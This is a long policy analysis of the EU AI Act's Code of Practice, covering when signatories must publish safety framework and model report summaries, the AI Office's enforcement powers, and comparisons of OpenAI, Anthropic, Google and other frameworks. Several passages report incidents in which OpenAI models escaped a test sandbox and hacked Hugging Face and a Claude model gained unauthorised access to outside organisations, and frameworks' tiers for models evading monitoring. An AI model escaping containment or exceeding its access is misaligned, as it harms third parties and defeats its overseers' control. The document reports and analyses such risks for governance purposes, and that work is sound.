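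In the March draft, signatories would publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The commitment did not name the Framework or the Model Report, and it left the extent and conditions of publication to a separate measure. The chairs wrote in their opening statement that they had mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the Code and added essential details, which gives little indication that the Code had lost an unconditional duty.

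The final text of July 2025 again covers both safety frameworks and model reports, but it requires only summaries of them, and still only where necessary. It no longer mentions public understanding. Unlike the drafts of November and December, it lets a company remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society.

| Version | What signatories would publish | Condition | What they could remove |
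|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Framework and a report on each model | None | Information that would substantially increase systemic risk; commercial information, if revealing it was out of proportion to the benefit to society |
| December 2024 | The Framework and Model Reports, "or similar documents" | None | As in November, with details that would weaken safety or security measures as an explicit example |
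| March 2025 | "Information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" | "Where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" | Left to a separate measure |
| July 2025 | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | "If and insofar as necessary", with an exemption for similarly safe or safer models | Details that would weaken safety or security measures; sensitive commercial information |

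Both sides of the argument about the word "necessary" can cite this history. The drafters dropped an unconditional duty to publish, so a signatory can reasonably argue that they accepted that some summaries would never appear. But in the March draft, the purpose of publication was to "enable" assessment and mitigation. The AI Office receives the full documents anyway and hardly needed a public version for that, so the drafters must have had outsiders in mind. They left "enable" out of the final text, perhaps only to shorten the sentence.

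### Whether the law left the drafters a choice

Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice help to apply the Act properly and should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The drafters could specify how a provider should meet those obligations, but they had no power to create new ones.

The Act does not require providers to publish their assessments of systemic risk. The closest provision, Article 53(1)(d), requires them to publish a summary of training content, which covers the data and not what the model can do. The AI Office prepared the template for this summary "in parallel and independently from the Code", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Annex XI requires providers of models with systemic risk to document their evaluation results and adversarial testing, but they only have to give this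 documentation to the authorities on request. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would not show how dangerous each model is.

The legislators therefore included a duty to publish for training data but not for risk assessments, so the companies were right about the literal text of the Act.

The drafters' legal argument is weaker if they meant that the Code could not require publication at all. The Code can ask for publication as a way to mitigate risk under Article 55, and requiring it only where necessary ties it to that purpose. The drafters also kept the unconditional duty in Measure 3.5 to publish the criteria for choosing outside evaluators. This suggests that the legal limit explains only part of the change. The drafters probably also considered how much work and exposure companies would accept in a code they were free not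 to sign.

The chairs never explained this reasoning in public in any detail. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say whether publication was among them. They asked the Commission for regular reviews of the Code, more staff for the AI Office, a technical foresight unit and a protected channel for whistleblowers, but not for more publication by companies. They said the AI Office would receive "unique information" about how companies manage risk, and they wanted the office to use it in international talks while respecting trade secrets.

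Companies' objections also changed their duty to report to the regulator. The November draft would have required them to send each report to the AI Office before the decision it concerned, in particular before a release. In December the chairs moved the deadline to the moment of release, because providers feared that earlier reporting might suggest they needed approval. At least one industry submission before the March draft urged the chairs to limit the Code to what legislators had put in the Act. The best-known complaint from the other side, CSET's criticism that the clause significantly reduces public scrutiny, came in July 2025, when the text was already final.

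The word "necessary" also appears in the drafting principles of the March draft. Oliver and colleagues included proportionality among them, explaining it as a requirement that measures be suitable, "necessary to achieve the desired end" and not excessively burdensome. Under this test, which is the usual one in EU law, a measure is necessary only if nothing less burdensome would work as well. A company could use this meaning to argue that a private warning to the people at risk makes a public summary unnecessary. However, the principle was a guide for the drafters, and the final chapter's glossary does not define "necessary" in this way.

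### What the AI Office has to keep confidential

If a company publishes little, the AI Office cannot simply publish the documents itself. Article 78 obliges the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The article protects the following in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
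- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The recitals of the Safety and Security chapter confirm that the same rules cover everything signatories send to the AI Office under that chapter.

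Article 78 binds the authorities, not the company. A developer can publish its whole Model Report, and it can't cite Article 78 as a reason to keep the report private. The authorities can still issue warnings under Article 78. If a Model Report showed that a model could disable a common type of industrial controller, the AI Office could presumably warn operators without releasing the report, but it would have to use its own words and avoid revealing the company's secrets.

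EU law also allows journalists and researchers to request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a complete Model Report would very likely fail on commercial grounds.

So the public depends almost entirely on what the companies decide to release, unless someone can make them release more.

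### What the AI Office can demand

The Act gives the Commission three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf.

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.
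- **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model itself, or have independent experts do it, if the information it has is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request that a provider comply with certain obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

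Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores one of these requests, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, which may include several of the smaller signatories. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

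The Commission began with its mildest power, asking leading developers in August 2026 about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found them less simple than the title suggested. By then the AI Office expected companies to have their documentation ready, and to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, so employees who thought their company was wrong to withhold a summary could report it.

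### Whether it could overrule a decision not to publish

The AI Office can examine such a decision, for instance by asking for the records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1. A company could be fined just for giving a misleading answer, and one that had no answer would at least have failed to document its decision.

If the Office then concludes that the company was wrong, it would need to take a further step before imposing a fine. The Code is voluntary, and Article 101 sets out fines for infringing the Act, not for breaking a code of practice.

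The Commission's easier option is to tell the company that it has not kept to Measure 10.2 and can't rely on the Code for that part of its compliance. This would be consistent with the Commission's guidelines for providers, in which it stated that it would focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The company would lose some of the legal certainty it signed the Code to get. It would then have to show that it had dealt with the risk by other adequate means, and if it could, the matter would probably end without the company publishing a summary.

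To impose a fine for the missing summary itself, the Commission would have to establish a breach of Article 55. It would need to identify a systemic risk that publication would have helped to assess or mitigate, and show that the company did not deal with that risk adequately in some other way. This would be difficult in most cases. For example, a Model Report might record that a new model can break into a widely used hospital records system. If the company told nobody outside the AI Office, the argument that it failed to mitigate the risk is strong. If it privately warned the software's maker, which then fixed the flaw, the argument is weak, even though the public never learned what the model could do. The Commission would have a better chance where the people at risk are too numerous or too hard to identify for private warnings to work.

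The Commission could also try to order publication, but the wording of Article 93, as adopted in 2024, makes this awkward. The power to request measures "to comply" covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, on which Measure 10.2 depends. The Commission can also request measures to mitigate systemic risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A public summary might count as such a measure, since the Code's glossary classifies Commitment 10 as a form of risk mitigation. By that stage, however, the Commission would be more likely to want changes to the model or its safeguards.

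Negotiation seems the most realistic way to get a summary published. During a structured dialogue under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A provider facing an investigation might well offer to publish more, because publishing a few pages is much easier than recalling a model. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

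In practice, the AI Office can decide that a signatory misjudged whether the condition was met, and can put pressure on the company over it. Fining the company for that mistake alone would have no precedent, and the company's best defence would be the clause's vague wording.

### Guidance on Measure 10.2

Clear guidance would weaken this defence. Signatories recognise in the recitals that the chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance", so a company would struggle to defend a reading that the Office had already rejected. In July 2025, the chairs asked the AI Office to continually supplement the Code with guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

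Neither the AI Office nor the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the Office discuss how to apply the Code, appears to have issued guidance on when a summary is necessary. The closest is the European Commission's report of 28 October 2026 on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. No similar report seems to exist for Commitment 10.

The report's method could still apply to publication. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and draws on two general principles of EU law. The first, *effet utile*, is that an interpretation should not deprive a rule of its practical effect. This counts against any reading of Measure 10.2 under which a summary is never due. The second is proportionality, which would help a company that had a less burdensome and equally effective way to reduce the risk. Together, these principles suggest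 that a company with a new flagship model should normally publish a summary but may keep it short. The report ends with practical recommendations and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A similar page on Measure 10.2 could include a list of when publication is necessary, a deadline, and a request that companies explain a decision not to publish.

The Code may also change. The chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027. The drafters could then restore some of the wording they had dropped, within the same legal limits.

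### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first real test of these powers involves two incidents from summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

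Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests for information in two speeches in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. According to its report, both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

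A Commission spokesperson later said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Rapporteur, cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Much of this should already be in a Model Report, which covers security measures, outside evaluations and any written reasoning that has become harder to follow. The Commission may have asked because the reports lacked detail, were out of date or did not yet exist for the models involved. Both incidents happened during tests.

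The weak point of the Commission's case is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers told journalists in October that this exemption puts the incidents out of reach. However, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's powers are weakest before release, when the public also learns least because a model under test needs no Model Report and therefore no summary.

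On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to use the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In Uuk's summary, the signatories do not ask for companies to publish more.

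None of the subjects officials have named concerns Measure 10.2, and neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish the replies. While the Commission holds them, Article 78 protects both the trade secrets they contain and the investigation itself. An incident could still lead to a publication under the Code if it undermined the justification in the Model Report for a released model. The company would then have to revise the report and, where necessary, publish a summary of the update under Measure 10.2. It is unclear whether either company has published its replies or an updated report.

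## The safety frameworks that signatories have published

Seven signatories develop models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. At least six of them have published a safety framework of some kind, but only OpenAI is known to present one as its public summary under the Code.

| Signatory | Document | Latest known version | Presented as a summary under the Code? |
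|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025, possibly revised by July 2026 | Not by name, but Anthropic links it to the Code |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 (first version) | No, it predates the Code |
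| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 (first version) | No, it predates the Code |
| Mistral AI | None known | | |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy, and Mistral was not among them. Mistral's entry here is based on that survey, which is also the main source for xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Any of the four may have published something since.

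### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework almost ten months after the duties took effect. The company had released GPT-5 five days after the duties took effect, so the AI Office should have had the full Framework long before the public saw a summary. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication, so the delay does not clearly breach it.

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary under the Code and its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. As a result, OpenAI uses one definition of systemic risk for both. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The AI Act's definition has no such figures and extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole, where harm often builds up without any one incident. OpenAI's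 definition doesn't exclude such harm, but the document covers only the four risks that the Code specifies. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI looked for other risks, as the Code requires, and found none.

For three of the four risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
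| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many methods of detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering of a biological threat by itself | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

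These descriptions are fairly concrete. OpenAI also explains how it allows for error. It treats the best performance it can draw out of a model as a lower bound on the model's capability, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The summary is less helpful on the measurable tiers that Measure 4.1 requires. OpenAI has set test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but the summary omits the scores, the names of the tests, and the tier that OpenAI's current models have reached.

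Most of the tiers come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy it has had since December 2023, with thresholds called High and Critical. Tiers 2 and 3 of the summary repeat the policy's biological and chemical thresholds, as quoted by METR, almost word for word. The upper cyber tiers follow the same pattern. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. That threshold corresponds to Tier 3, the highest in the summary. The Code requires at least one tier above anything the model has reached, so if OpenAI confirms the finding, it will need to add a fourth tier.

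OpenAI's published text sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because a campaign to sway an election depends on how many accounts it uses and whom it reaches, and a test of the model alone shows neither. However, a signatory can't leave out the tiers for a specified risk on the grounds that the science is young. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but not yet of this one. The full Framework may contain more. The paragraph on manipulation mentions "this risk tier" although no tier appears, which could be a remnant of a longer text or a careless edit. If the full version has no tier either, OpenAI does not comply with Measure 4.1, but only the AI Office can check this.

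The summary omits two other elements of Measure 1.1. OpenAI doesn't estimate when a model will pass the next tier. It also lists many safeguards without matching them to tiers, so readers can't tell how the safeguards change when a model moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The Preparedness Framework partly supplies the second element. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold.

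OpenAI covers the remaining elements in varying detail. It names the board of its Irish subsidiary as responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more, but it doesn't identify who holds the other three responsibilities in Measure 8.1. It "may" ask outside experts for advice, including on whether a proposed release is safe, but doesn't explain how much weight their advice carries. It may also run quick additional tests, for instance when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

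OpenAI is most specific about updates. It will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow it, and publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, a deadline that Measure 10.2 does not set. Its exemption from the six-monthly Model Report update is slightly broader than the Code's. OpenAI considers the update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, whereas the Code's exemption is for a model that has not changed.

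Readers can infer little from a general description, as the section on security shows. Its four headings follow the Code's appendix on security almost word for word. Under one of them, OpenAI writes that models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default. The models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Neither the escape nor the lack of monitoring contradicts the summary, which covers models in internal use only "in some cases" and does not commit OpenAI to monitoring every test.

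No later version of the summary seems to have appeared. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' policy pages, lists only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September 2026, though it doesn't cover the PDF. However, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suits the systems the company builds. OpenAI now requires monitoring that checks every token (a word or part of a word) during reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which takes about 20% extra computation. Since the public summary borrows its tiers from the old framework and refers to it for details of governance, OpenAI will probably have to revise the summary too.

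### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, five months before OpenAI published its own. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote at the time that it would also use the framework for "other regulatory requirements", but did not name the Code.

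Anthropic was more explicit two months later, when it rewrote its voluntary policy and listed the EU's codes of practice, together with laws in California and New York, among the rules that have begun to require developers "to create and publish frameworks". It added that it addresses these requirements through public documents, including the compliance framework. This is the closest Anthropic is known to have come to calling that document a summary under the Code. The wording also suggests that a leading signatory takes publication for granted. But it is weak evidence for the wide reading of Measure 10.2, because one sentence about three sets of rules has no room for the Code's condition.

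The framework sets out tiers for judging what a model can do, and explains how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights (parameters) and responds to incidents. In December Anthropic listed the risks as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the list on its transparency page also included harmful manipulation. Either Anthropic had revised the framework or the first description left a category out. If the July list is right, the framework covers all four specified risks. Neither description mentions forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, or how responsibility is divided within the company.

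Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is older and better known. The company first published it in 2023 and has revised it often. The latest known version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is 3.4, effective from 8 July. Version 3.3 appeared six weeks earlier and added a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The two documents now cover different risks, so neither alone gives a complete picture of the dangers Anthropic assesses. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, a large rewrite from February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research centre GovAI. Anthropic gave no explanation. The compliance framework still covers all three, but Anthropic's list of risks there leaves out automated research and development,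 for which the voluntary policy has a threshold.

### Google's single framework

Google has kept and expanded the policy it first published in May 2024 rather than write a separate document for regulators. The latest known version is 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It does not mention the Code or describe itself as a summary.

Even so, Google seems to have written parts of it with the Code in mind. The company will review the framework at least once a year, and earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been "materially undermined". The Code uses nearly the same words. This version also adds a section on internal governance and a procedure for deciding when an updated model needs a full reassessment, both of which correspond to elements of Measure 1.1.

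Google's framework is built on critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Three of them cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Two more cover machine learning research and development. A model reaches one of these if it has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Version 3.1 adds a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two of these, and one covers CBRN weapons. A model reaches the other if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

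Google has a threshold for all four specified risks, including manipulation, for which OpenAI has none. Google shares OpenAI's doubts about manipulation and labels its threshold exploratory, but still defines it. A model meets the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Google also goes further than OpenAI in tying precautions to thresholds. For each critical level, it recommends a level of security against theft of the model, using a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2, with additions against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for the three kinds of misuse; level 3 for accelerating AI research; and level 4 for automating it. Google describes a procedure for developing safeguards on the model's use instead of listing them. Staff develop safeguards, test how well they hold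 up, and write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model will not cause a stated kind of harm). A governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure also covers risky uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

Google does not firmly commit to the recommended levels. It may accept a lower level if other developers' similarly capable models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It also considers level 4 worthwhile only if the whole field adopts it. These exceptions are reasonable for one company, since securing a model achieves little when an equivalent is free to download. But they mean the public can't predict from the framework how Google will protect a given model.

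The document is brief on other points. Its governance section is one paragraph, in which Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities but names no roles. Google gives no dates for reaching any level. The closest it comes is an "alert threshold" set slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment, but it doesn't publish these thresholds either. Google also states that it "may" involve outsiders, including governments, where appropriate.

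Version 3.1 lacks the dates and the division of responsibility that Measure 1.1 asks for, so Google has probably given the AI Office a fuller document. The public framework would then serve as the summary, though it isn't labelled as one. Measure 10.2 does not require a label, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Google regards this document as its summary or believes it doesn't have to publish one.

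### The older policies of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Before OpenAI and Anthropic wrote documents for regulators, people could compare companies with the Code only by using the companies' voluntary policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) compared the Code's measures with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.0 of Google's framework and xAI's August 2025 framework. For xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, the voluntary policies are still the latest known frameworks.

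METR reports that Microsoft, xAI and Amazon all define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe safeguards and conditions under which they would not release a model. Microsoft grades a model's capability as low, medium, high or critical, using written descriptions because it considers them more flexible. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmark scores. This makes its thresholds easier to check, but its framework only describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may" use. Amazon sets critical thresholds and promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses one. Of the three, only Microsoft also sets conditions for halting development.

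Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not list harmful manipulation among their main risks. Microsoft and Amazon cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and either autonomy or automated AI research, while xAI covers malicious use and loss of control. Microsoft and Amazon published their policies while the Code was still in draft, which easily explains the omission, but it would be harder to excuse in a document they presented as a summary today.

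Cohere, one of the smaller signatories, had also published a framework by the end of 2025. It deals with more everyday harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The safety chapter may not cover any of Cohere's models.

### The dispute over separate compliance documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have two documents because they need to go beyond the law. OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently than laws do, and it doesn't want to depend on their training compute thresholds. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as a statement of what best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" regulation.

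*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one document. The review gives no reasons, but separate documents are clearly harder for readers to use. To find out what OpenAI will do when a model can help novices make biological weapons, for example, a reader has to find the tier in one document, recognise it as the High threshold in another, and look up the safeguards there.

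The best argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the Framework is about incentives, though neither company makes it openly. The AI Office can ask a signatory about any failure to follow its Framework. If a company put all its goals in that document, a cautious lawyer would advise it to set fewer. A separate voluntary policy lets the company announce goals it might miss.

The drawback of a voluntary goal is that a company can also abandon it without legal consequences. Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and note that an escape clause had always weakened the promise. They also report that some people lost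 trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the change.

The same rewrite supports an argument on each side. The policy that was supposed to go beyond the law no longer covers cyber attacks or nuclear weapons, so "otherwise differs" turned out to include covering less. That undercuts the companies' main justification. But the compliance framework still covered those risks after the company's own priorities had moved elsewhere, and a single document might have dropped them, at least in the public version.

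Having a single document does not guarantee quality either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve policies were voluntary, and most were the only framework the company had published. The GovAI reviewer considers version 3.1 of Google's framework better than its predecessor, but finds its governance section thin, its line between "significant" and "severe" harm unexplained, and its threshold for undermining human control vague.

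On the whole, the completeness of the document meant for regulators matters more than the number of documents. Keeping OpenAI's document separate would do little harm if it listed the safeguards for each tier. It doesn't, so the public needs a voluntary policy, which OpenAI can change as it likes, to understand the official summary.

### The frameworks against Measure 1.1

Even where two companies have a tier for the same risk, the tiers are hard to compare, and the same model could reach one company's tier but not another's. For biological weapons, OpenAI's Tier 2 covers help for novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google's critical level covers help for people with low to medium resources, measured against a world without generative AI, and requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Microsoft's "high" level covers helping people with some scientific education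 make a known weapon, or helping experts make a new one.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, sees this as a problem for enforcement too, because the AI Office has to judge companies by their own definitions. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as safe and when a company may stop testing. Companies could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. The full Framework already has to contain some of this information, but a summary may leave it out, and a common format would make the omission obvious.

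The most striking gap is that neither OpenAI nor Google publishes an estimate of when its models will reach the next tier, although the full Framework must contain one. Companies have a reason to withhold these estimates, because they hint at future products. But few items would be more useful to outsiders who need time to prepare. If any part of a Framework is necessary for others to mitigate risk, these estimates probably are, and a company could round the dates enough to protect its launch plans.

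The table below compares each published document with the main elements of Measure 1.1. It leaves out Mistral, for which no document is known, and the voluntary policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. The marks for Anthropic are based on its own descriptions of its framework. Those for xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are based on METR's survey, which records whether a policy covers a subject but is not organised by Measure 1.1. A question mark means that these sources do not show whether the document contains the element. "Absent" means that the element is missing from the public document, though the full Framework may contain it.

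| Element of Measure 1.1 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers for all four specified risks | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Safeguards needed at each tier | Absent | ? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Estimated dates for passing the next tier | Absent | ? | Absent | ? | ? | ? |
| Influence of governments and other outsiders on decisions | Partial | ? | Partial | ? | ? | ? |
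| Who is responsible for systemic risk | Partial | ? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| When the company runs quick additional tests | Partial | ? | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| How the company updates the Framework | Present | ? | Present | Present | Present | Present |

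## The model reports that signatories have published

No signatory is known to have published a document labelled as a summary of its Model Report under the Code. The public instead gets system cards, which developers were already publishing when the Code was a draft, and some longer risk reports from Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI has come closest to explaining how a system card relates to a Model Report. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it writes that the results of its assessments go into a Model Report and that details also appear in its system cards. This makes the card look like the public version of the report, though OpenAI doesn't call it a summary. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI also published a short safety overview on its website and referred readers to the full card. Most people would call the overview a summary, but it summarizes the card rather than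 the Model Report.

Google also publishes both safety reports and shorter model cards. Google DeepMind says on its Frontier Safety Framework page that the full results of its evaluations are in its safety reports, "and summarized in our model cards". Google may base its safety reports on what it sends the AI Office, but it doesn't say so on that page.

Anthropic's transparency page lists the voluntary commitments behind each of the company's practices. For system cards and Risk Reports, it lists the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit and the Seoul AI Business Pledge, but not the EU Code.

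None of this puts a company in breach of the Code. A document meets the Code's minimum if it describes the assessment results and the safeguards, whatever it is called, so comparing the documents' contents is more useful than comparing their titles.

### The latest flagship models

The table covers the newest known flagship model from each of four signatories. Google has two rows because it announced a stronger model less than a month after the previous one. A question mark means the answer is unclear. The table omits Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft because it is unclear what they have published about their current models.

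| Model | Release | Safety document | Specified risks covered | Safeguards | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | System card, same day | Chemical and biological, cyber, part of loss of control; manipulation unclear | Own section | SecureBio, which published its own report |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | System card, November 2026 | ? | ? | ? |
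| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026 | Safety report and model card, October 2026 | All four | Own sections, including tests of how well they hold up | Used for at least three risks; names unclear |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October, widely available 10 November 2026 | None known | ? | ? | ? |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | All four | Some test results | ? |

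Four of the five launches came with a safety document or were soon followed by one. At least two of the four cover all the risks the Code specifies. It is unclear whether any of them mentions the Code, but the headings in OpenAI's and Google's documents follow the companies' own frameworks.

Gemini 4 Carbon may not have a model card. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which is the kind of model for which a public summary is hardest to avoid. Two weeks later, Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has an entry for Argon from 13 October and one for a smaller model from 5 November, but none for Carbon between them. That version of the list may predate the wider release,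 and Google could have published a card on the day of that release. If it didn't, its most capable model has less public documentation than the model it overtook.

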